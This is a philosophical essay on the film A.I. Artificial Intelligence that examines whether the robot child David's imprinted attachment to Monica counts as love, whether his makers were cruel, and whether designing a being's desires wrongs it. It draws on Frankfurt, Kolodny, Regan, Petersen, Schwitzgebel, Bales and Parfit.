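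A potion does seem to corrupt love in one way, by overriding the commitments and tastes an adult already has. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, Titania dotes on a weaver with a donkey's head, and is disgusted once the charm has gone. She can say afterwards that it wasn't really her, but David can't, because he had hardly any commitments for the code to override. Imprinting him is closer to forming his character than to attacking it.

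The potion argument therefore fails as it stands, because an attachment with a strange origin can still be love. David's attachment may still not be love, but the reason would be what it makes him want and do.

### Frankfurt: love as a necessity of the will

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended an account of love that makes it unusually easy to count David's attachment as love. *Some Mysteries of Love* (Frankfurt, 2000) describes love as, roughly, a concern for the beloved's flourishing for the beloved's own sake. The lover can't accept anyone else as a substitute. Frankfurt also calls love a necessity of the will, meaning that the lover can't start or stop loving simply by choosing to, and so can't help taking the beloved's needs as reasons to act. Strong feelings often accompany love, but he doesn't think they are essential.

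Frankfurt denies that love has to be a response to the beloved's merits. He says that he loved his children before he knew much about their characters, and that they became precious to him because he loved them. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) goes further and says that love "can have anything as its cause". That would include the ten words and the hand on the back of the neck that cause David's attachment.

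On Frankfurt's account, neither the speed nor the source of David's attachment prevents it from being love. A second after Monica reads the imprinting code, David can't help his attachment, and it is fixed on her alone. He may also have free will in Frankfurt's sense. A person wills freely when the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by, and Frankfurt sees no reason why causes outside a person's control couldn't produce that match. David never shows any sign of wishing he didn't love Monica.

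It is much less clear that David cares about Monica's good. At the moment of imprinting he has had no chance to show such care, though he could already be disposed to. The later evidence is mixed. After he stuffs himself with spinach, Monica holds his hand while engineers slide circuit boards out of his chest. He notices that she is upset and tries to help by telling her not to worry because it doesn't hurt. But when he asks her whether she will die, he is worried about being alone. Varner observes that when David imagines Monica loving him, he talks about what she will do for him and never about what he could do for her.

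Varner also objects that a boy who loved Monica would have been sorry that Martin nearly drowned in the swimming pool. Even if David felt nothing for Martin, he should have understood that Martin's death would break her heart. Instead he draws her pictures, and he doesn't apologise until she is about to leave him. This is the best evidence against him before he reaches Manhattan, but such remorse is a lot to expect of someone so young. David grabbed Martin because other boys were threatening him with a knife, and the adults who pulled Martin out left David at the bottom of the pool, so he may not have realised that he had done anything.

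In the forest, almost everything David says is an attempt to get Monica to keep him. Frankfurt warns against confusing love with dependency and obsession, and David looks dependent here. He may still love her, since someone can care about another person's good and also be terrified of losing her. But the scene mostly shows how much he needs Monica and gives little evidence of how much he cares for her.

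Frankfurt's account also fits David's case poorly. Frankfurt thinks that parents' love for their small children comes closest to pure love, and critics have accepted more of what he says about parents than about other people. For example, *What can we learn about romantic love from Harry Frankfurt's account* credits him with some success on parental love but argues that he overlooks what is valuable in romance and friendship. But David is in the position of the small child, and small children are not disinterested. A four-year-old who screams when his mother leaves for work wants her to stay for his own sake. C. S. Lewis, in *The Four Loves* (1960), called this need-love, distinguished it from the gift-love that works for someone else's good, and still considered it love. If Lewis is right, David's attachment can be love of the kind that young children have, even if it would be a poor sort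 of love in an adult.

Even a four-year-old, though, loves more than his mother. He also loves his grandmother, his bicycle and chocolate. Bright Lights Film Journal argues that meals and bedtimes are games David plays for Monica's sake, since he needs neither food nor sleep, and asks whether we can make sense of a love unconnected to any other need. The essay finds in Teddy a balanced concern for Monica, Martin and David, along with some sense of his own interests. Judging by their behavior, Teddy may be better at love than David, even though nobody read him an imprinting code.

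### Kolodny: love as valuing a relationship

Niko Kolodny thinks that Frankfurt leaves out the lover's reasons. In *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), he argues that to love someone is to value a relationship with that person, and to value the person as the other party to it. A father who sits up all night with one sick girl rather than another can explain that she is his daughter. He takes that as a reason to care for her, and he is open to the worry and grief that go with it. Kolodny's view explains why the father wouldn't accept an exact copy of her, since the copy wouldn't be the girl he brought up. It also implies that love can be a mistake, as when someone loves a person with whom he has no real relationship, or one who treats him so badly that the relationship isn't worth valuing.

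Just after the code words, David has very little relationship with Monica to value, because he has been in her house for only a short time. If love requires a shared history, he doesn't love her yet. But family ties don't always require one. An adopted baby becomes the new parents' son when they take him on, before they have done anything together, and Kolodny doesn't think that being someone's child depends, as friendship does, on how the two people feel. Monica signed the letter and read the words. If that made her his mother, then David was right when he called her Mommy, and he had a relationship to value within seconds.

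Even so, the relationship wasn't why he loved her. The code made him love her and believe she was his mother at the same time, and he would have felt and believed the same about anyone who read it aloud. This partly revives the potion argument in a better form. Love can have a cause, but on Kolodny's account it should also involve seeing a reason, and David doesn't seem to be responding to one at this point.

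By the time Monica abandons him in the forest, David has reasons for his attachment. She has given him Teddy, comforted him during the repair, read to him and defended him against Henry. He asks to come *home*, a word he could hardly have meant on his first day. So on Kolodny's account, his attachment has a better claim to be love now than when she imprinted him. But if he were wrong to value the relationship, he could not discover it. An older child might decide that a mother who drives away doesn't deserve his devotion. David will value the relationship whatever she does to it, so it is partly luck that he has good reasons to.

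Sven Nyholm and Lily Frank ask in *From Sex Robots to Love Robots* (2017) whether a human being and a robot could love each other. They identify three things people commonly want from lovers: to be a good match, to value each other as particular individuals, and to be steadfastly committed. They don't rule out that a robot could in principle meet these conditions, but it would need mental capacities far beyond those of robots at the time. Commitment is especially hard because people want a partner who chooses to stay, and a robot that can't leave hasn't made that choice.

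David values Monica as a particular individual to an alarming degree, and he stays attached to her, but not by choice. As a husband, he would therefore fail Nyholm and Frank's condition that love involve choice. But they are writing about romantic partners, and no one asks a small child to commit himself to his mother. Their condition is a good reason to doubt that Cybertronics could sell a robot spouse that really loved its buyer, but it has less force against a robot son. In David's case, the human is the one who doesn't love in return.

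### Whether he must first have been loved

The essay in Bright Lights Film Journal objects that nobody, including a human child, can love without first having been loved, which it calls the One Hand Clapping thesis. The thesis comes from a view in recent philosophy that a creature comes to have beliefs and desires only by entering a community that already treats it as having them. Parents talk to a baby as if it understood, and in time it does. On this view, a mother likewise loves her baby long before it can love anyone, and her love brings it into what the essay calls the love economy. The child may or may not return love later.

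David loves before anyone loves him, which the essay argues is the wrong order, because it leaves nothing to measure his attachment against. Nobody could tell it apart from an arbitrary fixation. His two thousand years of asking a statue for help show how wishful it was to call it love. The thesis would also explain his quest. He can't become flesh, but if Monica loved him, his love would be real, and he would be real in that sense too.

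The author concedes that the essay has no room to properly defend the thesis that nobody can love without having been loved, and that the evidence for this thesis in the film is indirect. The thesis also makes it hard to see how anyone loved first. Presumably love developed gradually among animals that cared for their young. If so, love can arise without earlier love, and being loved is only the usual route to it. Similarly, someone who learns French by living in France really speaks French, and so would someone who somehow got the same ability overnight from a brain surgeon.

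The thesis also depends on Monica not having loved David, which isn't obvious. Something made her go through with the imprinting, and after he ate the spinach she stayed by his side although Martin resented it. Joe's explanation, in the words of Christianity Today's *A.I.: Artificial Intelligence Directed by Steven Spielberg*, is that David merely meets her emotional needs. Joe's work as a gigolo gives him reason to see things that way, and he has never met her. If she had felt nothing for David, she wouldn't have wept in the forest. If her feeling was enough to let him into the love economy, his bond may have begun as a fixation and become love while he lived with her.

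The point about scale still holds. A loved child learns how much affection is welcome, when it is a nuisance, and that his mother still loves him when she has shut the bathroom door. David never had time to learn this, and Martin's coaching didn't help. Martin said that if he told Monica he loved David, she would have to love David too, because she loved Martin.

### The other David

The double whom David meets in Manhattan is friendly. David says of Monica, "She's mine", and beats him to pieces.

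Varner regards David's destruction of the other robot as proof that he is possessive and not loving. David sees the robot as a threat to the affection he receives, and he never wonders whether it might be as alive as he is. Varner adds that children don't kill their rivals for a parent's attention, though a robot might.

The scene does count against David's concern for Monica. The other David has never met her and cannot harm her, so her good does not require destroying him. Frankfurt says that love need not be returned. If David wanted only for Monica to flourish, he could have left the other David alone. He attacks because he wants Monica to love *him*, and the other David threatens that hope, since if David is one of many, she could love another just as well.

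But a person can have that wish and love someone too. Humans also kill out of jealousy, as the husband who murders his wife and frames Joe does in this film, and we don't conclude that humans are incapable of love. Bright Lights Film Journal finds aggression and possessiveness in most of the film's human couples. It argues that if real love must be free of these things, hardly anyone in the story loves, but if love is whatever humans normally manage, David may well qualify. Gamez asks whether the fault lies in David's programming or in the way people have treated him. It could easily be both, since by this point his mother has left him in a forest and a showman has tried to dissolve him in acid.

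The essay also suggests that David is confused about what makes him unique. Identical twins are different people because they have lived different lives. No other David was Monica's first robot child, or went through the forest and the Flesh Fair as he did. Kolodny would say something similar about love. Monica could value David for what has happened between them, and a newly built robot would not have that history with her. David thinks he must be the only one of his kind, and Hobby makes the same mistake when he consoles David by telling him he was the first. If a boy went berserk on discovering that he had a twin, we would pity him, but we would also think he had misunderstood something.

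David's next actions are hard to reconcile with Varner's reading. If he were a machine for getting rid of rivals, he would attack the rows of copies he finds when Hobby leaves him alone. He doesn't touch them, and instead lets himself fall from the building.

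## Whether it is cruel to build love that cannot be undone

Whether or not David's attachment is love, it makes him miserable once Monica has gone, and Cybertronics designed it so that nobody could ever remove it. Philosophers disagree about what cruelty is, and although it is natural to call this design cruel, some of their definitions imply that the company was not.

### Delight and indifference

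In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), the American philosopher Tom Regan distinguished two kinds of cruelty. A torturer who enjoys making others suffer shows sadistic cruelty, while someone who causes suffering without feeling the pity they should shows brutal cruelty. Regan called the second kind brutal because we expect such indifference from a lion with its prey but not from a human being. Causing pain isn't enough for either kind, since dentists cause pain without being cruel. Thomas Hobbes had already linked cruelty to indifference in the seventeenth century. He defined it as having little sense of other people's calamities, and he doubted that anyone could enjoy those calamities for their own sake.

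Statman (2022), in *Cruelty, Sadism, and the Joy of Inflicting Pain for its Own Sake*, defends a narrower view, on which cruelty is a disposition to delight in inflicting suffering. On this view, cruel people needn't understand that their victims count morally. Someone at the Flesh Fair who enjoys making a robot scream could therefore be cruel, even if he sincerely believes that robots are only property. The staff at Cybertronics would not be cruel, because none of them wants David to be unhappy. They laugh when Hobby stabs Sheila to demonstrate her memory for pain, but they think she has no feelings to hurt.

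The philosopher G. Randolph Mayes, in *Naturalizing Cruelty*, also wants to drop indifference from the definition, so that scientists can study cruelty as a single trait. He admits that he is fairly indifferent to millions of sick and starving people abroad, compared with his own family's minor troubles. He argues that such indifference has many causes and explains very little. This is a fair objection to calling every indifferent person cruel, but Regan's brutal cruelty is indifference to suffering that one has caused, and Mayes did not cause the suffering he describes.

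Mayes also imagines two brothers who love doing things that hurt people. Cyrus savours his victims' pain, while Seth has more fun when he doesn't think about it and feels bad when his mother makes him think about it. Mayes expects most readers to call both brothers cruel. Hobby is a little like Seth. When Hobby meets David in Manhattan, he calls him a success story and is thrilled by the journey David made out of desperation.

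In *Putting Cruelty First* (1982), Judith Shklar examined what follows from treating cruelty as the worst evil. She defined it as wilfully inflicting physical pain on a weaker being to cause anguish and fear. That definition can't apply to Cybertronics, since the imprinting doesn't hurt and the company wants David to be content. In *The Liberalism of Fear* (1989), Shklar widened the definition to include emotional pain that stronger people deliberately inflict on weaker ones for their own purposes. This comes much closer, because the company is stronger than David and its purpose is to sell him.

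A defender of Cybertronics could still object to the word "deliberately", because the company intends David to love Monica and merely foresees that he will grieve. Many moralists think this distinction matters. Mayes, who is sceptical of it, gives their usual example of someone who gives a patient a lethal dose of morphine to relieve suffering, knowing but not intending that it will kill. The comparison doesn't help Cybertronics much, because the patient who suffers the side effect also gets the relief, whereas David grieves so that somebody else can have a devoted child.

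Another difficulty is that a company has no feelings, so it can't fail to feel pity. The philosopher John Kekes, whom Mayes quotes, treats cruelty primarily as a trait of people, and calls an action cruel if it is the kind of thing a cruel person would do. On this view, a kind engineer could take part in a cruel project. Barrozo (2015), in *Cruelty in Criminal Law*, finds four conceptions of cruelty in legal sources, one of which doesn't depend on an agent at all. He mentions that his soap is labelled "cruelty-free". People who buy such soap care whether animals were harmed, whatever the chemists' motives.

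Regan (1980), in *Cruelty, Kindness, and Unnecessary Suffering*, discusses a common cosmetics test in which experimenters drip a concentrated solution into one of a rabbit's eyes and measure the damage. Regan argues that the case for stopping such tests doesn't depend on the tests, or the people who run them, being cruel. Likewise, it could be wrong to build David even if it were not cruel.

Brutal cruelty does seem to fit, however. In the captions at the University of Auckland, Hobby tells David that the team lost track of him for a while, then found him and chose not to show themselves. They let a frightened child keep searching because they were curious about where he would go. When David learns that he isn't one of a kind, he says that his brain is falling out. Hobby asks whether he would like to meet his "real mothers and fathers" and goes to fetch the team. Hobby isn't heartless, since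 he speaks to David tenderly and has lost a son himself, but he pays close attention to what David can do and hardly any to how David feels.

### The case against Cybertronics

The argument that it was cruel to build David has five premises:

1. David can suffer.
2. How well his life goes depends on Monica's presence and affection.
3. Monica can leave him, and one day she will die.
4. Cybertronics foresaw this.
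5. The permanence of his love serves the buyer and the seller, and does nothing for David.

If all five are true, the company knowingly gave a child a need that would make him suffer, for other people's benefit.

Anyone who thinks David feels nothing can stop at the first premise. The rest of the argument assumes that he can suffer.

The evidence that David's welfare depends on Monica is that he turns down everyone else. As the Flesh Fair hunters approach, a robot nanny with good references offers to look after him, but he only asks her where the Blue Fairy lives. Joe urges him to stay in Rouge City, and David says goodbye. When another David robot suggests that they read together and be friends, David destroys him.

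How much this evidence shows depends on what makes a life go well. If it is getting what one wants, David's life could hardly go well without Monica, because he wants almost nothing else. If only pleasure and pain count, the answer is less clear, because the narrator describes David as still speaking to the statue "in hope", and a hopeful child isn't in constant agony. Some philosophers think that friendship, knowledge and achievement are good for people whether or not they want them. On that view, Teddy's company already makes David's life better, though he barely notices it. So David's welfare may not depend entirely on Monica, but it depends on her far more than a healthy child's depends on any one person, which is enough for the argument.

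Monica can leave David, and she will die. Doctors kept Martin in suspended animation for five years, but nobody in the film expects to live forever. Rejection is also most likely among the customers Hobby most wants, couples waiting for a licence to have a child, because those who get the licence will no longer need a substitute. The Swintons are in this situation at the end of Aldiss's story.

Cybertronics's contract covers unwanted children, so the company must have foreseen that parents might change their minds. Its choice of test family is harder to excuse, because it placed its first imprinted child with a couple whose own son might come back. A member of Hobby's staff says that few of the company's 2,000 employees met the requirements and that Henry's family tragedy may make him the best qualified.

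There is less evidence that the company thought about death. It had reason to, since robots in the film can outlast their owners. One of the old robots in the cage at the Flesh Fair boasts that he was *Time* magazine's Mecha of the year seventy-five years ago. Yet the terms that Henry explains cover only a parent who decides not to keep the child, not one who dies. Perhaps nobody at Cybertronics considered the question, but a company that sells unending love to mortal customers without asking what happens when they die isn't much better than one that asks and doesn't care. It could have foreseen that David might outlive his parents, even if it could not have foreseen his two thousand years in the ice.

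Gamez suggests that knowing your robot child loves you irreversibly could make you feel special and bring you closer to it. He thinks imprinting would also suit robot husbands and wives, since nobody wants to buy an expensive spouse who then falls in love with someone else. Imprinting would protect owners from betrayal and abandonment, but it gives David no such protection from Monica.

Permanent imprinting also benefits the seller, because it prevents a second-hand market. Suppose a family keeps a robot child for ten years and the robot lasts seventy-five. If the robot could love each new family in turn, it could serve seven families, but because it can't, Cybertronics can sell each of them a new one.

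The argument also needs to show that David's suffering is needless. The philosopher Paul Russell, in *Vice dressed as virtue*, defines cruelty as wilfully and needlessly inflicting pain and suffering on another creature. Hobby would deny that David's suffering is needless, because he believes that his product will "fill a great human need". But childless couples need a child to love them, and it isn't obvious that they need one who can never stop or love anybody else. Teddy shows that other designs are possible. He is fond of the whole household, and he went from Martin to David without distress. When the boys compete to see which of them he will come to, he avoids choosing by calling for Mommy.

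Hobby could answer that Teddy is a toy, and that couples who want a child will insist on permanent love. This may be true, but it only shows that Cybertronics needs permanence to make the sale. It doesn't show that permanence benefits David in the way that drilling benefits a dentist's patient.

### O'Brien on the imprinting scene

Geoffrey O'Brien, who reviewed the film for The New York Review of Books in August 2001, thought the scenes in the Swintons' house showed how adults can use children for their own emotional gratification. He found the imprinting scene horrifying, and worthy of Kubrick's *The Shining*. It reminded him of the love potion in *Tristan and Isolde*, except that it works without magic and affects only David. From then on David has a fixation that will never grow richer or deeper, and he becomes, in O'Brien's phrase, "a machine for unfulfilled longing".

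O'Brien is right that the film's potion, the imprinting code, works only on David, and this matters morally as well as dramatically. The potion in the legend binds both Tristan and Isolde, so neither has to fear that the other will lose interest. The code leaves David unable even to want to leave Monica, but she gives up nothing by reading it and can still leave him.

But O'Brien also thinks that David is only a product of design, not really an "I". In that case there is nobody for Cybertronics to be cruel to, and the scene is horrifying only because it makes love look mechanical. His reading of the scene supports the argument about cruelty only if one rejects his view of David.

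The scene is also gentler than his description suggests. Monica keeps a hand on David's neck and checks that she isn't hurting him. She is lonely and has grown fond of him, and she doesn't seem indifferent to how he will feel. If there is brutal cruelty here, the people who wrote the words on her sheet of paper are responsible for it. David's longing is also fulfilled for a while, because he has the mother he wants.

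### Fifty years with Monica

Monica expects to live for another fifty years. If she had kept David and loved him until she died, and he had then lasted another 2,000 years, she would have been there for 50 of his 2,050 years, or about 2.4 per cent.

Even a mother who never abandoned David would have died and left him bereaved for nearly all of his existence. By abandoning him in the forest, Monica deprived him of at most fifty years with her, and he would have spent the other two thousand without her anyway.

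The film leaves open whether David experienced most of those years, so they may not count toward the cruelty. The narrator explains that he eventually stopped moving, but that his eyes stayed open through each night and the next day. After the future robots wake him, he asks whether Monica is out shopping with Martin, and they have to tell him that she died long ago. A child who had been conscious for two thousand years probably wouldn't ask that. This is only weak evidence, because David never had much idea of time and once had to ask his toy bear whether fifty years was long.

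The calculation can exclude David's time in the ice. The robot from *Time* magazine has lasted at least seventy-five years, so David might reasonably have expected to last as long. The middle row of this table is a guess between the extremes.

| Years for which David is aware | Share of them with a faithful Monica | Years without her |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 67% | 25 |
| 150 | 33% | 100 |
| 2,050 | 2.4% | 2,000 |

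A quarter of a century is still a long time for a small child to miss his mother. David would avoid bereavement altogether only if he lasted no longer than Monica, and Cybertronics may have known how to arrange that. When hunters scan Joe in the woods, one remarks that he has no expiration date, which suggests that robots normally have one, though it could be just the date on a licence.

### What makes the bond harmful

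The permanence of David's love does no harm by itself. It leads to bereavement because he is long-lived and loves only one person, who is mortal. If Cybertronics had imprinted him on a robot mother who would last exactly as long as he did and could never stop loving him, his love would be just as permanent, but he would never lose her. He also wouldn't outlive a human mother if he stopped working after fifty years.

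David loves one person permanently and outlives her, but even together these facts don't account for how badly off he is. A woman widowed at forty might also love her husband until she dies at ninety. People would be sorry for her, but they wouldn't assume that love had ruined her life. She has friends and work, and perhaps children. Her grief changes, and in time she may be glad to think about him.

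David's love doesn't change, so he still wants Monica to read to him and tuck him in after she has died. If his love had been permanent but able to grow up, he could have kept loving her and also found other things to do. Much of the harm therefore comes from the feature Hobby advertises most warmly, which is that his perfect child never changes.

A second parent would have helped a little. If Monica had read out Henry's name as well as her own, David might have had someone left when she died. But Henry would have died too, and by the time Monica left David in the forest, Henry was more eager than she was to be rid of him.

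The bond's irreversibility harms David after he loses Monica. If someone could switch off his love, he would still lose her and be just as distressed on the first night, but somebody could help him afterwards. The fact that his love is unconditional matters mostly if she leaves him while she is still alive. A boy who could get angry with his mother for driving away might eventually have stopped looking for her.

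### If Monica had loved him

Someone could reply that the film shows only one unlucky placement. Before Martin recovers, David makes his parents' bed, is learning how Monica likes her coffee, and seems content. If she had loved him for fifty years, he would have been a happy child for longer than any human has. Twenty-five years of grief afterwards might not outweigh that happiness.

This is a good reason to think that David's existence could be worth having, but it doesn't clear Cybertronics of cruelty. A man who pampers a dog for ten years and then leaves it to starve has treated it cruelly, even if the dog had a good life on the whole. The fifty happy years also depend on somebody who is free to leave at any time. Cybertronics could control David's feelings but not Monica's, yet it made his happiness depend on hers. If Gamez is right that many owners would abandon their robots, her behaviour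 was not unusual.

The reply would be much stronger if Cybertronics had matched David's lifespan to Monica's and had a way to make sure she kept him. He would then have had a devoted mother for as long as he lived. One might still object to designing such a desire into anyone, but it would be hard to call it cruel.

### Whether parents do the same

Like David, human children don't choose their parents, and nearly all of them become attached for life. Parents know they will probably die first. If it was cruel to build David, it seems cruel to have a baby too. A few philosophers, such as David Benatar, think it is wrong to have children, but most people would sooner conclude that the argument against Cybertronics is flawed.

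The figures seem to support the objection. If a woman has a son at thirty and both live to eighty, he has her for fifty years, or 62.5 per cent of his life, and is without her for thirty. If David lasted seventy-five years and Monica never abandoned him, he would do slightly better, with her for fifty years, or 67 per cent of his life, and without her for twenty-five. Leaving out the time he spends trapped in the ice, the proportion of his life spent bereaved can't be what distinguishes him from a human son.

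A human son who is fifty when his mother dies may be heartbroken, but he can feed himself, he has had decades of practice at being away from her, and other people matter to him. David would still need Monica as much when she died as he did on the day of the imprinting. A young child whose mother dies is in a position more like David's, and adults rightly regard this as a disaster. They find the child someone else to live with, and with luck he becomes attached to them, but David could not become attached to anyone else.

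Cybertronics built David to remain permanently as dependent on his mother as a four-year-old, unable to accept anyone else, and made this a selling point. Suppose a drug could do the same to a human boy. A mother who gave it to her baby because she liked being needed would be doing something terrible to him, even if she adored him and never left his side. Ordinary parents put up with being needed less each year, and most of them try to bring it about.

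### Whether permanence protects him from being sold

The ban on reselling an imprinted child could benefit David. A robot who loved each owner in turn might pass through a dozen homes as the families grew bored. Human children who move repeatedly between foster families often do badly, and social workers try hard to find them a permanent home.

The adults' commitment makes a foster child's home permanent. A couple who adopt take on legal duties, and they can't simply send the child back when their own son gets better. Monica's agreement with Cybertronics lets her do that. David is the only one who can't get out of the arrangement, and because he can't be passed on to another family, the company destroys him if he is returned.

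Cybertronics could have banned resale without altering David's feelings, just as laws against selling human children don't require altering the children. The company is willing to sell Davids itself, and has boxes of them waiting in Manhattan.

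## Whether David is wronged by having been designed to love

If Monica had loved David all her life and he had stopped working on the day she died, the argument from suffering would not apply. But Cybertronics would still have decided what he wanted most, for the sake of its customers. Some philosophers think that this alone would wrong him. Others think that a being is not wronged if its maker gives it a strong desire and the means to satisfy it.

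### Petersen's defence of designed desires

The philosopher Steve Petersen's *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007) gives the fullest defence of designed desires. Petersen imagines robots with minds comparable to ours that want, by design, to do jobs people find unpleasant. He counts these robots as persons and accepts that enslaving a person is wrong, but argues that a robot that loves doing laundry is not a slave because it does not work against its will. The robot must have this desire from the start, because Petersen thinks it plainly wrong to give an existing person servile desires that he would have refused.

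He compares such robots to retrievers. Breeders gave these dogs their love of fetching because it suited hunters, but anyone who throws a stick for one can see that the dog itself wants to fetch. Fetching is part of a good life for a retriever, and preventing it would be unkind. A retriever made as clever as a human, with this desire left unchanged, would fetch more resourcefully and enjoy it just as much. Humans would find such a life dull only because they don't have the desire.

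People may still suspect that a desire is less their own if somebody else put it there. Petersen (2011), in *Designing People to Serve*, answers that nobody chose to feel hungry or to enjoy making a baby smile. If we learned that God had designed us, we wouldn't conclude that our desires had never really been ours.

He then imagines the Person-o-Matic, a machine that builds a person to any specification at the push of a button. One button produces someone who takes unusual pleasure in mathematics. Natural selection might produce such people in the distant future, and it wouldn't be wrong to give birth to one. The machine could make a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of such a person, and it is hard to see how the original could be free if the duplicate isn't. Petersen then considers buttons for a person who loves making others happy and a person who loves clean laundry, and asks each time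 what has changed. If the mathematician is free despite having an inborn passion, the person who loves clean laundry should be too.

Kantians object to using a person merely as a means to someone else's ends. Petersen replies that the laundry robot pursues its own end when it washes our shirts. He also accepts that its employers would have duties to it. If the robot reasoned its way out of its desire, as Gandhi could reason himself out of eating, nobody could rightly make it carry on. If nudity became fashionable and the laundry ran out, people would have to give the robot unnecessarily dirty clothes to wash.

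The argument works well against the complaint that David's love isn't really his. Hobby's team gave him the capacity for it, but David is the one who loves Monica, just as the dog is the one who wants the stick. It is less clear that this desire is good for him. Petersen rules out designing someone to lead a "predictably miserable life", and he admits that he sometimes can't shake the feeling that there is something "ethically fishy" even about the buttons he defends.

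### Joe's purpose and David's

Gigolo Joe also thinks he and David are the same kind of thing. In Rouge City he tells David, "You were designed and built specific like the rest of us," according to the captions at the University of Auckland. Joe doesn't seem to resent having been designed. When David asks why he does one of his flourishes, Joe answers that it is just what he does, and he boasts that robots like him are better at their work than any human could be.

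Joe's purpose is easy to satisfy because he needs lonely people, and Rouge City is full of them. He gets a lot of business outside a church, from people who went in looking for their maker. If one customer gets tired of him, he can find another. He believes his customers love what he does for them, not him, and this doesn't appear to bother him.

David wants Monica to love him, but nothing he does can guarantee that she will. Monica can't guarantee it either, because people can't love someone just by deciding to. Only she can satisfy his desire, whereas anyone can dirty a shirt for a laundry robot that has run out of work.

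The philosopher Mark Walker, whom Petersen quotes, imagines a case closer to David's. The Mary Poppins 3000 is a robot nanny that is satisfied only when it is looking after your children, Jack and Jill. It hurries from the assembly line to your house and begs for the job. Like David's desire, the nanny's is about particular people, so looking after other children would not satisfy it. Unlike David, though, the nanny wants something it can do itself.

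| Robot | What its makers designed it to want | What it takes to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Petersen's laundry robot | Clean laundry | Its own work and a supply of dirty clothes |
| Walker's nanny | To look after Jack and Jill | Its own work, for as long as they need a nanny |
| Joe | To please customers | His own skill and any willing customer |
| David | To love Monica and have her love him | Monica's love, which neither of them can produce at will |

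David wants Monica to tuck him in and tell him a hundred times a day that she loves him, and he wants her to do these things because she loves him. If she had only pretended, a good performance would have made him believe that he had what he wanted when he did not.

Hobby told his staff that by love he meant the love of a child for its parents, and a small child's love includes wanting to be loved. This weakens a reply Cybertronics might make, that it designed David only to love and that his wish for love in return is a side effect. An engineer who could separate loving from wanting to be loved might have built a David who was happy just to make Monica's bed. Petersen's defence would cover that robot much better, but it would be more like a butler than the son Hobby had promised.

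Cybertronics treated David badly by risking his happiness, even if Monica does love him all her life. In the same way, a driver who speeds past a school treats the children badly even if he hits nobody.

### Self-respect and the freedom to reconsider

The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies to Petersen in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (2025). He builds on his earlier proposal with Mara Garza that an artificial being with the moral standing of a human should have a proper appreciation of its own value. His most extreme example comes from Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, in which an intelligent cow invites diners to choose parts of its body and then cheerfully goes off to shoot itself. Even though the cow wants to be eaten, its makers have done something terrible, because it thinks its life is worth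 less than a diner's meal.

Schwitzgebel argues that recognising the worth of other people is important, and that it would be odd to make an exception for oneself. If you see a train full of passengers in a mirror and think they all deserve respect, you shouldn't change your mind about one of them on realising that it is you.

David isn't much like the cow. He begs for his life at the Flesh Fair and tells Joe that he is special and unique. When Monica wants to leave him in the forest, he argues with her, whereas a perfectly obedient robot would have got out of the car. But he judges his own worth largely by whether she loves him or might come to. He apologizes and offers to improve, and it never occurs to him that she might owe him something. Schwitzgebel thinks a person should be ready to stand up to people who treat him badly. David has enough self-respect to do this with the showman, but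 not with Monica, who matters most to him.

Schwitzgebel and Garza also think that such a being should have a long time to explore other values and perhaps reject the ones its makers prefer. This is how they would distinguish a robot built to wash dishes from a human who chooses to. Schwitzgebel describes Cam, who has cleaned up the student cafeteria at his university since graduating there in the 1980s. Cam likes the work, stops professors for short intellectual conversations and spends his weekends riding a motorcycle through the desert. His life isn't servile, because it suits him and he could leave if the job became unpleasant. David can't reconsider whom he loves, even though his childhood never ends.

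Petersen partly agrees. He thinks being a person probably requires the ability to reflect on one's desires and reconsider them. When he calls a desire hardwired, he means it is about as strong as hunger, which people can sometimes overcome. But Henry means that nobody can undo David's love. Petersen's defence doesn't fully cover David, because it assumes a freedom that David seems to lack.

Petersen argues that, on Kant's view, using a being incapable of autonomy, or self-government, to do laundry wrongs it no more than using a washing machine wrongs the machine. This is hard to accept about David, because a human four-year-old isn't very autonomous either, and people can certainly wrong a four-year-old.

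### Autonomy and the maker's attitude

In *Against Willing Servitude*, Adam Bales (2024) objects to creating willing servants, even ones who are happy, are free to leave and have never wanted anything else. He argues that creating them impairs their autonomy, partly because their desires depend on somebody else's. A willing servant wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and would stop wanting to vacuum if the human stopped wanting the room clean. Bales compares the servant to a wife in an example by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see.

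This objection mostly doesn't apply to David. He likes to please Monica, but he doesn't want whatever she wants. When she wants to drive away without him, he still wants to go home with her.

Bales also uses an example from Alfred Mele that fits David better. Ann, a graduate student, is industrious and Beth isn't. The dean hypnotises Beth, and she becomes as industrious as Ann, with the same values. Beth now seems much less autonomous than Ann, although their minds are alike in the relevant ways, so autonomy must depend partly on how people acquired their desires. On Mele's account, as Bales interprets it, a maker compels a being by giving it desires that it can't shed. Humans probably have a few such desires, for food and warmth, but they can revise many others. David has one that he can't shed, and almost everything he does serves it.

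In 2019 the philosopher Bartek Chomanski shifted attention from the robot to its maker, arguing that building robot servants is wrong because it shows manipulativeness, which he compared to the vices Aristotle described. He granted that such robots might do more good than harm and that, on some accounts of autonomy, they could be fully autonomous. He modeled manipulation on highly effective subliminal messaging, which makes people want something without giving them a reason to want it. *Can we design artificial persons without being manipulative?* extends the objection to many artificial persons who aren't servants, so it could apply to a robot whose maker sells him as a son.

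Hobby does look manipulative. He shapes a child's deepest desire to suit a market, and when a colleague asks what the parents will owe the child, he changes the subject to Adam. But this fault in his character doesn't necessarily wrong David. If a man has a baby just to annoy his brother and then brings it up well, the child may not have been wronged, despite the father's bad motive. Bales's objection is more useful here because it concerns something David himself lacks.

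Parents, too, often have children because they want to be loved. Bales suspects that a maker can choose a being's goals without impairing its autonomy if the maker has the being's flourishing in mind and leaves it plenty of freedom to decide how to flourish. Most parents try to do this. Hobby's presentation, by contrast, is about what childless couples need, and his perfect child never changes.

### The non-identity problem

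Cybertronics could reply that without this design there would have been no David. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a baby. Because she is so young, she gives her child a bad start in life. If she had waited several years, she would have given a child a better start, but it would have been a different child, from a different egg and sperm. The child she has would not have been better off if she had waited, because he would not have existed. If his life is worth living, it is hard to say whom she has harmed, although many people think she should have waited. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

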